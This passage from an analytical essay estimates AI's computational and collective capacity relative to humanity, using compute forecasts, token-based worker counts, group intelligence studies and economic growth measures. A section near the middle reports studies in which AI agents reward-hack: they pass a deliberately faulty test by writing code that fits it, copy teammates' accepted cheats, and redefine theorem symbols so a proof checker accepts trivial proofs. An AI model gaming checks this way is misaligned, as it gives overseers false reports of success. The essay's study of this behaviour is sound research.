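If the brain estimate is off by a factor of 100, the crossing moves by about four years at the faster rate and five at the slower one. Kurzweil's figure for humanity, 10^26, puts the crossing in 2032 at the faster rate. The chip that Carlsmith uses as an example reaches its quoted speed with 16-bit operations. Counting those operations halves the stock and delays the crossing by seven to nine months.

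As a claim about chips, Musk's current date of 2030 or 2031 is close to what the middle estimate implies, but it may already be outdated. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that a single supplier shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything sold by the end of 2025. At the two growth rates above, the total stock at the end of 2026 is 50 to 66 million H100-equivalents. If 10^13 is enough for a brain, AI chips overtook humanity in computation some time in the second half of 2026, with no other observable sign that this had happened.

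Reaching the crossing at 10^15 would take the equivalent of 4 billion H100s, which would strain budgets and power grids. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by 70 percent a year. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring total annual spending to about $8 trillion in 2030. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips kept getting about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the crossing would be delayed until about 2039.

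Electricity is a similar problem, and Musk himself named it in 2024 as the next bottleneck after chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres running about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Its power use tripled that year while its computing power rose about fourfold. If energy efficiency improved at that pace worldwide until mid-2030, 4 billion H100-equivalents would still need about 1.2 terawatts, over a third of the electricity the world generates today.

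The count also has to be corrected for how the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, because installation takes months. The five best-equipped frontier labs probably had less than half of the operational total, and they use part of that for training and research. Google and Meta also run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. By outside estimates, these systems used roughly half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. The split inside such companies is so uncertain that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's share at anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

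If 16 million chips were running, half of them on general models and at 65 percent of their peak speed, they would be equivalent to about 5 million at peak speed, and the crossing would come 14 to 18 months later. But people don't work all the time either. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, and if they work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, their working time is about a ninth of all human brain time. Comparing the chips with working time alone makes the crossing come about two years earlier. Each of these corrections matters less than the uncertainty about the brain.

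Energy use is a related physical measure. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations by the power they use: roughly that of humanity at the time (Type I), of a whole star (Type II) or of a galaxy (Type III). Carl Sagan later made this a continuous scale, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, with P in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and scores 0.73. Each increase of 0.1 means ten times the power. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, still closes with sections on the way to Types I and II. Power use is easier to verify than computation, but it is an even weaker guide to what a civilization can do. At 20 watts each, all human brains together use 160 gigawatts. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would use about 22 gigawatts at OpenAI's rate, or about a seventh as much, but they had only a two-hundredth of the brains' computation if each brain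 performs 10^15 operations per second.

### Growth from better algorithms

Chips are only part of the growth that forecasters count. Genewein and colleagues build their rate for effective compute from three annual factors:

1.5 (more computation per dollar) × 2.5 (more dollars) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to 10, which produces their ten-billionfold gain over a decade. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which is higher than either growth rate for the stock of chips. With 2.5 in place of 3.75, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and the gain over a decade falls to about 560 million. But if the algorithmic factor is 6, as in one estimate they cite, their own hardware figures give a gain of about 3 × 10^13 over the decade. Both forecasts are defensible, and they differ by a factor of nearly 60,000.

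Even if the investment boom ended, Genewein and colleagues would expect the cost of running a fixed job to fall by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The algorithmic factor has a narrower meaning than the others, because it measures how fast the computation needed for a fixed achievement falls. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a new standard for recognizing images. The number of FLOP needed to train a model to the same score has since fallen about threefold a year, which gives the factor of 3. The factor has no obvious value for things that no model could do at the start, because there is no earlier FLOP count to compare with the new one.

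If the AI software of 2025 got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the formula for the crossing date, with tenfold growth and a ratio of 200, gives 2.3 years, and AI overtakes humanity in spring 2028. If the software got a hundredth as much, the crossing moves to 2030, and if it got a hundred times as much, the crossing happened in spring 2026. Carlsmith's figure can't show which of these dates is right, because it is conditional on having the right software.

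### How many workers the chips could run

AI labor is effective compute expressed in workers. Ord writes it as

L = CA

where C is the computation devoted to the work and A is its efficiency. Suppose a model can do an accountant's job at an accountant's pace on 10^13 FLOP per second. Then A is one worker per 10^13 FLOP per second, and a data centre that performs 10^18 can run 100,000 accountants. Halving the computation that each one needs has the same effect as building a second data centre.

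Ord notes that this formula lets economists model AI research without deciding how to measure intelligence. However, L can grow without any worker becoming more able, so he calls a runaway increase in L a labour explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

No one has measured A for work in general, so people often count tokens instead, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second these chips could write if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. The estimate assumes that each stage of the work takes as long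 as the slower of two tasks, doing the arithmetic or moving data in and out of memory. Epoch AI then checked the results against 111 test runs of the previous version of the model and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30 percent of their peak memory speed.

The answer depends heavily on how much the model has to read. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, as in an ordinary question, the chips could write 20 billion tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as when an AI agent works through a large body of code, they could write 500 million. One can turn these totals into workers in several ways:

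| One "worker" is | Tokens per second each | Workers, long inputs | Workers, short inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person talking without a pause | 3.3 | 150 million | 6 billion |
| the average AI use of a Meta employee | 12 | 43 million | 1.7 billion |
| one copy of the model at a speed users accept | 35 | 14 million | 570 million |
| the full daily allowance of some Apple engineers | 290 | 1.7 million | 69 million |

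The first row assumes 150 words a minute. The Meta row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the company's 85,000 employees each use about a million output tokens a day. The Apple row is based on reports that some engineers may spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. These two rows show how much AI help a person uses, which may be much more or much less than the amount needed to replace that person.

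The same chips can therefore count as anywhere from 1.7 million to 6 billion workers. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, they would equal 16 million brains. Most token counts come out higher because Kimi K2.6 needs little computation to run. For each token, it uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights (the numbers it learned in training) and performs two operations per weight, so a copy writing 35 tokens per second needs around 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, plus some extra to keep track of what it has read. That is less than a four-hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for a brain. We can't tell from the token count whether this means the brain estimate is too high or a copy of Kimi K2.6 is much less than a person.

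Actual use is lower than capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. If eight in nine of those tokens are input, AI systems write about 560 million tokens per second. People speak about 2 billion tokens per second, assuming roughly 16,000 words per person per day. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would produce more words than people speak within about seven months of the estimate, but few people would say it had then become smarter than everyone combined.

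### Sixteen million brains by speed, eighty by memory

Operations per second leave out memory, which also limits what hardware can do. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain but, as Carlsmith recounts, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every step. The Blackwell systems in Epoch AI's calculation have about 800,000 terabytes of fast memory in total. By speed they amount to 16 million brains, but they have enough memory to store the synapse strengths for only 80 such simulations. A cleverer design than Izhikevich's would probably need far less memory, but also far fewer operations.

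Comparisons over time have the same weakness. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) adds memory and the links between chips to the usual count of operations. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, on this broader index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

AI systems need so little memory because copies of a model share the same weights. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, one rack of 72 Blackwell chips serves about 870 users at once from a single set of weights that takes up half a terabyte. Storing 870 different models of that size would take 435 terabytes, but the rack has only 13.4. The low cost of AI workers therefore depends on running copies of the same model, and these copies tend to make the same mistakes.

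Many copies of a language model also can't do the work of one long train of thought, because a model writes its tokens one after another, each depending on those before it. At 35 tokens per second, an argument a million tokens long takes eight hours, whether the data centre is running one copy or a billion. Extra chips allow more people to use the model, and putting more users on each rack slows them all down. Extra copies do help when a problem splits into parts, although Ord notes that even then twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done. He also emphasises the "generation time", the time that AI systems need to produce an improved successor. In his models, growth can't head towards infinity at a definite date unless this time shrinks towards zero, however large the workforce becomes.

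Computation is only an input to intelligence. Carlsmith's report lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 2020. At 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, that was enough for 400 brains, yet nobody could make it do the full range of work one person can do. Producing the missing software also takes a lot of computation. One image-recognition model in the report needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. In a count of operations, each one has the same value whether it is used to train that model, run it or choose which advertisement to show.

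A count of worker-equivalents at least refers to work, but it applies only to work the model can do. If Kimi K2.6 can draft a contract but can't tell when the client is hiding something, doubling the number of chips helps only with the drafting.

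## Testing groups of people and groups of AI agents

A count of the workers that the world's chips could run doesn't measure how well those workers would perform as a group. To find out, somebody has to give a group a task and score the result. Psychologists do this with small groups of people, and computer scientists now do it with groups of AI agents, which are language models that take many steps on their own, use tools and can read one another's work.

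### One factor for small groups

The method is modeled on intelligence tests for individuals. Three people work together on a series of different tasks and give one joint answer to each, so the scores belong to the group. If groups that do well on one task also tend to do well on the others, factor analysis extracts a general factor from the group scores, as it extracts g from individual scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) found this factor in two studies with 699 people and called it c, for collective intelligence.

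In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgments, planning a shopping trip and typing. Each member had taken an individual intelligence test beforehand. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

Scores on the five tasks correlated at 0.28 on average, and the first factor accounted for 43 percent of the differences between groups. That is less impressive than it sounds. If n tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first factor accounts for a share of

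(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For five tasks and r = 0.28, this comes to 42 percent, but five tasks with nothing in common would still give 20 percent. A method that counts only what the tasks share gave 31 percent. The factor correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation between groups on the puzzles and a seventh on brainstorming.

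A group's c predicted its result at checkers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52. The members' average intelligence (0.18) and the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.13) hardly predicted it. But with only 40 groups, the usual margin of error means the true correlation could be as high as 0.47 for average intelligence and as low as 0.25 for c.

The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, and the first factor accounted for 44 percent of the variance. The final task this time was an architectural design. Among 63 people who did it alone, the more intelligent did better (a correlation of 0.33). Among groups, the members' average intelligence again did not significantly predict performance.

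Woolley and colleagues then looked for what predicted a group's c. Groups had a higher c if their members were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and if they shared the conversation more evenly. In the groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was speaking, unevenness in speaking turns correlated with c at −0.41. Groups with more women also had a higher c (0.23), largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

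*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor, c. How the members worked together predicted c best, about twice as well as their individual skill did. Individual skill came second, ahead of the make-up of the group, and played a larger part than it had in the 2010 study. Anita Woolley and Thomas Malone worked on both studies, so the pooled analysis is not an outside check.

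### The dispute over c

Some outside checks did not support c. In *Not As Smart As We Think*, Barlow and Dennis (2016) studied groups whose members communicated only by computer and found no collective intelligence factor. *High-performing teams* describes a comparison of 21 experiments that suggests one reason for the mixed results. Groups performed consistently on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning, but it took several factors to explain their scores on tasks that involved conflict, planning or creativity. Most of a civilization's hard problems, such as ending a war or housing a growing city, involve conflict or planning.

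In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Bates and Gupta tried to replicate the 2010 findings in three studies with 312 people. They found that individual IQ explained around 80 percent of the differences in group performance.

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalyzed data from six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. Crede and Howardson also suspected that two statistical artifacts had inflated the correlations between tasks. One is low effort, since a group that doesn't try will do badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. The other is the nested structure of the data, in which the same people's results recur within a group. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that the critics had misinterpreted the evidence on individual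 tasks, and that the data do not support treating members' effort and abilities as artifacts. Woolley, Kim and Malone agreed that the measures need improvement. Part of this disagreement is about whether to call effort an artifact, since a group that reliably tries hard is better at many tasks either way.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate final task, half the figure from the first study. At that correlation, c accounts for about 7 percent of the differences between groups in final-task performance. Researchers had taken members' own intelligence into account in only five of the samples, with 366 groups. Members' IQ correlated with final-task performance at just 0.06, but that estimate also rests on five samples, and Rowe and colleagues warned against concluding from it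 that c matters more than IQ.

Some small groups therefore probably perform better than others across different tasks, at least well-structured ones, but the effect is modest and researchers dispute its cause. The cause matters for claims about a civilization. If Bates and Gupta are right, better thinkers make better groups almost automatically, but if Riedl and colleagues are right, a civilization could gain as much or more from the same people learning better habits of working together.

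### Two million agents on a social network

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the second view to the whole history of intelligence. They argue that each past leap came from a new social unit, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe's grain accounts worked even though the scribe did not understand what they did for the economy.

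Evans and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. In an earlier study, they found that reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, produce something like a debate among several viewpoints, even though they were trained only to reach correct answers. Encouraging the debate made the models more accurate. Agents can also copy themselves, divide a problem among the copies and recombine the results. Evans and colleagues therefore expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through billions of people interacting with even more agents, and deny that it is a single quantity one can place above or below human scale.

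The history fits the work on cumulative culture, but it doesn't show that individual minds matter little, because chimpanzees also live in groups and haven't developed grain accounts. The debates inside reasoning models are also weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. If one model can produce the whole debate, a single system could have the benefits of a society without other members.

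Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an embryonic glimpse of this future. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tested it. The network had over two million agents, which posted, commented and voted without human direction. Li and colleagues set a stricter standard than c, which only compares groups with other groups. For them a group of n agents has collective intelligence if its joint result g beats the best result that any member gets alone:

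g > max(f₁, …, fₙ)

They planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted tasks at three levels of difficulty. The hardest were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The middle level was school arithmetic. Different agents had posted the necessary facts as separate comments, so a solver had to read them all. The easiest was a counting game, in which an agent only had to read the last number and post the next one.

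| Task | Posts | Posts with a reply from a regular agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| Scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were correct |

Two models that often powered the agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly answered 7.0 and 15.7 percent of the exam questions when working alone. The network correctly answered 0.14 percent. Nearly all of this gap comes from questions that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that drew any, the discussions reached 3 right answers, while the two models alone reached 5 and 7, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

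Li and colleagues also tested whether reading the comments, with explicit answers removed, helped nine models. Three improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. These changes are mostly noise. GPT-5.2 rose from 8.6 to 14.3 percent with the comments, but in the other comparison it had scored 14.3 percent on the same 35 questions without them.

So the test mainly measured whether agents reply. Somebody who posted two thousand exam questions on a social network for people would probably get little response either, and nobody would conclude that humanity can't answer them. The test does show that two million capable agents with a place to talk don't start solving problems together on their own. Discussions barely went beyond one round of replies, even under the most popular posts, and 76.5 percent of the comments on the exam questions were superficial or irrelevant.

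### Which tasks a team improves

Agents work together when somebody organizes them, but the benefit depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. The teams used much of their token budget on messages between agents, which left less for planning than a single agent had.

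Teams also tended to help little, or to do harm, once a single agent could do about 45 percent of the tasks alone. If that holds for stronger models, the gain from adding agents will shrink as each agent improves. Even the best result, 81 percent, is well short of one agent's performance multiplied by the size of the team.

### Why a million copies are not a million minds

On some tasks, the amount of work a group can do grows in proportion to its size. A million copies of a model can translate a million letters, because each copy only has to get its own letter right. This doesn't hold when all the members judge the same question, such as whether a bridge design is safe or what the bridge will cost.

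Suppose n judges each estimate the cost, and each is typically wrong by £20 million. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of a million estimates is typically wrong by only £20,000. Now suppose that the errors of any two judges correlate at r, perhaps because they all learned steel prices from the same outdated source. If σ² is the variance of one judge's error, the variance of the average is

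σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a million judges and r = 0.1, m is 10. Their average is typically wrong by £6.3 million. Adding another billion judges would barely reduce this error, because m cannot exceed 1/r.

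| Judges | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

For a million copies to count as even half a million independent judges, r would have to be about one in a million. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary with the question, but it is probably not tiny. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Errors should be even more closely correlated among copies of one model.

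People also share teachers, newspapers and fashions. If their errors on some question correlate at 0.1, all 8 billion of them are equivalent to 10 independent judges. Humanity is still far more intelligent than ten people, because most people are never working on the same question. The formula limits only what a crowd gains by judging one thing together, not what it gains by dividing up the work or by searching for something that is easy to check once found. If a thousand copies of a model each try a different route to a proof, only one needs to succeed. But the copies share blind spots, so if the model can't produce the necessary idea, all thousand attempts fail.

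### How agents catch one another's faults

The formula treats r as fixed, but agents that read one another's work can become more alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this for one fault, reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each working session counted as one agent. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

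Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by the automatic tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33 percent cheated. Further experiments traced much of this to a single sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

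Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer that read the submissions rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The rejected code still showed a working method. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. With one cheater in an unmarked record, 61 of 80 agents cheated; one warning cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

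Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that changed only the shared file, because neighbours work on the same problem and may find the same trick independently. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not persist in these networks.

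Claude Opus 5.5 resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A team of different models might therefore stop a fault from spreading where a team of copies would not, but someone has to know which model will resist. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and he planted the first cheat himself in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

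A similar fault arose, without anyone planting it, among 100 Google DeepMind agents that were proving theorems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivially true, and the proof-checking program did not detect this. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the trick. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Anyone judging the group by its score would have mistaken this for a breakthrough. The library also let agents build on one another's honest work, so simply removing it would hinder that too.

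### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Few tests give a group of people and a group of AI systems the same questions under the same rules, but the forecasting platform Metaculus runs one. Contestants give probabilities for future events, so nobody can look up the answers, and their forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would almost certainly differ by at least that much.

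The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer, they still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, finishing 12 points behind the professionals. The formula for correlated judges assumes that all the judges are equally good. But when most of the added members are worse than the existing ones, a larger team can be less accurate even if its errors are more varied.

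This is about as fair a comparison of groups as one could ask for, but it doesn't show how many times better one group is than the other. The score is a difference, with zero meaning a tie, so it can't be converted into a percentage by which the professionals were better in 2025. The test also compares ten people with ten programs at only one skill, and ten other people chosen at random would probably have lost.

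### No second civilization to test

The factor c can't be scaled up from groups of three people to a civilization of 8 billion, because calculating it requires many groups and there is only one worldwide civilization. Like IQ, c also has no true zero.

The habits that make a small group work also have no obvious equivalent in a whole civilization. Five people form 10 pairs and can all hear one another, while eight billion people form 3.2 × 10^19 pairs, nearly all of which will never exchange a word. Civilizations coordinate people through prices, laws, journals and search engines, where a small group can rely on taking turns to speak. No one has tested whether a civilization that is good at one kind of problem also tends to be good at others.

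The standard that Li and colleagues use is easier to apply, but a civilization passes it trivially. A civilization is better than its best member at building airliners today, and it would have been better at building ships in 1700. Passing the test both times doesn't show how much the civilization improved in between.

Nobody can give a whole civilization a test either. People would have to stop what they were doing and attend to the question, and a low score might only mean that hardly anyone replied, as on Moltbook. Real emergencies come closest, since a pandemic does get everyone's attention. But pandemics differ in difficulty, and nobody can rerun the 1918 influenza with today's institutions.

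Countries are an imperfect substitute. There are about 200 of them, five times as many as the groups in the first study of c, and researchers could score each on public health, engineering, schooling and disaster relief, then extract a factor from the scores. But countries share their science, their medicines and increasingly their AI models, so they are not separate in the way that groups of strangers are, and the factor might reflect little more than wealth. Like an IQ ranking, it would also miss any progress that all countries made together.

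## Reading intelligence from economic output and research

Economic output reflects progress that all countries make together. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew about 40-fold between 1820 and 1992, while population grew fivefold and output per person eightfold. These multiples do not necessarily measure how much smarter civilization became.

### The case for output

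Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year. It has a true zero, because an economy can produce nothing, and converting it from pounds to dollars multiplies every figure by the same constant. By Stevens's test it is therefore a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one GDP is 40 times another. GDP estimates also cover a long period. DeLong (1998) used Maddison's estimates for the years since 1820 and extended the series into prehistory.

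Prices also supply the weights that a list of skills lacks. If a heart operation costs 500 times as much as a haircut, it counts 500 times as much in GDP, and no committee has to decide whether virology matters more than astronomy. But the weights reflect ability to pay as well as need, so a vaccine against a disease found mainly in poor countries adds little to GDP, even if it was hard to invent.

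### Oil, machines and governments

A country's economic output can grow without a matching rise in its intelligence. Equatorial Guinea's output grew by about 150 percent in 1997, soon after oil companies began pumping from a large offshore field. Machines can also raise output in this way, since a farmer who buys a tractor ploughs more land without being able to design one.

Institutions are harder to set aside. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person in South Korea is nearly 30 times that in the North, although the two populations lived in one country until 1945. The gap is not evidence that South Koreans are smarter, but it may count in a claim about the intelligence of a whole civilization, because a civilization includes its institutions.

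### One economy, two growth rates

To compare output in two different years, statisticians have to value both years' output at the same prices, and the choice of prices can change the result enormously. Suppose a country produces only bread and translations. In the first year, it produces 100 loaves and 100 translated pages, each sold for £1. Ten years later, it produces 100 loaves, still at £1 each, and 10,000 translated pages at a penny each.

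| Prices used | First year | Ten years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's | £200 | £10,100 | 50.5-fold |
| Later year's | £101 | £200 | 2-fold |

The American statistical office takes the geometric mean of two such answers, which here is 10. It compares each year with the next and multiplies the results, so prices change little within each comparison. The mean is a sensible compromise, but all three figures describe the same output of loaves and pages.

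Maddison expressed his estimates in 1990 dollars and, according to DeLong, converted currencies at rates meant to keep purchasing power constant. At 1820 prices, the multiple would probably be far above 40, because the goods that have multiplied most are often those whose prices have fallen most. Many goods, such as penicillin, had no price in 1820. William Nordhaus calculated in the 1990s that conventional price indices had overstated the price of artificial light by a factor of about a thousand since 1800, mostly because they tracked the prices of candles and lamps instead of the price of the light they produced.

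Free goods cause the opposite problem. If phones now translate everything for free, translation has a weight of zero at the later prices. Output is then £100 in both years, so measured growth is zero, even though everyone can read foreign newspapers.

AI is unusually exposed to both problems because its price falls so fast. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year on average. If the price of a service fell at that rate and customers bought ten times as much of it each year as the year before, suppliers' revenue would still shrink by 23 percent a year.

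### Slow tasks and their share of costs

Suppose a country spends £50 billion a year on paperwork and £50 billion on nursing. Software then makes paperwork 100 times cheaper. People want twice as much of it, so the country spends £1 billion on it. If the software makes paperwork another 100 times cheaper, the country saves less than £1 billion of the £51 billion it now spends on both.

The first hundredfold improvement therefore freed almost half of the country's spending, while the second frees less than 2 percent, even though the two are equally large when judged by paperwork alone. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, using the performing arts as his example. Work that is hard to speed up takes a growing share of costs. Nurses' wages also have to rise, or nurses would leave for better-paid jobs.

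Genewein and colleagues expect the same of AI. Cognitive tasks that still need humans would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. In science, the bottleneck may be validation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* has "the new validation bottleneck" in its subtitle. Testing one drug in patients still takes years, even if a laboratory can generate a thousand candidates in a morning.

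### Productivity as what is left over

Economists try to separate knowledge from machines and hours of work by calculating total factor productivity (TFP). They start from the growth of output and subtract the part that additional capital and labour can explain:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, capital and labour account for 2 percentage points of the output growth and TFP for the remaining 1.

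TFP is a residual, so it contains everything that the other terms miss. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. It includes the effects of better technology, better management, less corruption and good harvests, as well as errors in the statistics. A restaurant that keeps its staff and ovens but loses half its customers in a recession becomes less productive by this formula, even though its cooks are as skilled as before.

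Subtracting capital's contribution to output can also remove the intelligence that AI adds, because data centres count as capital. If a bank doubles its output by renting more AI agents, and the cloud company builds another data centre to run them, growth accounting credits much of the gain to capital and leaves little for total factor productivity (TFP).

### Jones's equation

Charles Jones proposed a formula in 1995 for how researchers turn existing knowledge into new knowledge. In the notation that Ord uses,

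dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of a researcher.
- λ, at most 1, allows for duplication. Two teams may make the same discovery, and larger teams spend more time coordinating.
- β, above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have made the easy discoveries.

With λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the research workforce raises research input only tenfold, because 100^0.5 = 10. At first, technology improves ten times as fast. If the workforce then stays the same size, growth slows as A rises and returns to its original percentage rate once A has grown by a factor of 100^(λ/β).

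How soon this happens depends on the ratio β/λ, which one can estimate from history. If research effort has to grow by x percent a year to keep technology growing by y percent a year, the ratio is about x/y.

### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in many industries and firms as the growth rate per researcher. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its level then. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their finding that research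 productivity in the whole American economy halves every 13 years.

For chips, research effort grew by about 7 percent a year while density grew by about 35 percent (both compounded continuously), so β/λ is about 0.2. For the whole economy, effort has to grow by about 5.3 percent a year, so β/λ is about 3 if technology grows by 1.8 percent. Ideas are therefore much harder to find per unit of progress in the whole economy than in chips, even though research productivity fell faster in chips.

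With the same hundredfold workforce and λ at 0.5, technology in the whole economy would rise 4.6-fold in about 33 years before growth fell back to its old rate. The original workforce would have raised it 1.5-fold in that time, so the larger one would leave the economy with three times the technology it would otherwise have had. For chips, the same formula gives a ten-billion-fold rise before growth slows to its old rate. That would put thousands of transistors into the area of one atom, so the formula must stop holding long before that point.

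The ratio also matters for a research workforce made of AI, whose size grows as its software becomes more efficient (L = CA). Ord shows that with fixed hardware, technology then grows in proportion to A^(1 + λ − β), so in this model growth runs away if β is smaller than λ. Chips would meet that condition, but the economy as a whole would not. People who forecast an intelligence explosion disagree partly about the ratio for AI algorithms.

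Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the study, questions why Bloom and colleagues compare the number of researchers with a percentage rate of growth. The objection is a strong one. Twenty doublings raise the number of transistors on a chip about a millionfold, so the next doubling adds about a million times as many transistors as the first did. With 18 times as many researchers, each one now adds over 50,000 times as many transistors. Whether researchers have become less productive or vastly more so depends on whether output is measured as percentage growth or as transistors added, and neither measure indicates that they have become less intelligent.

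### Kremer's million years

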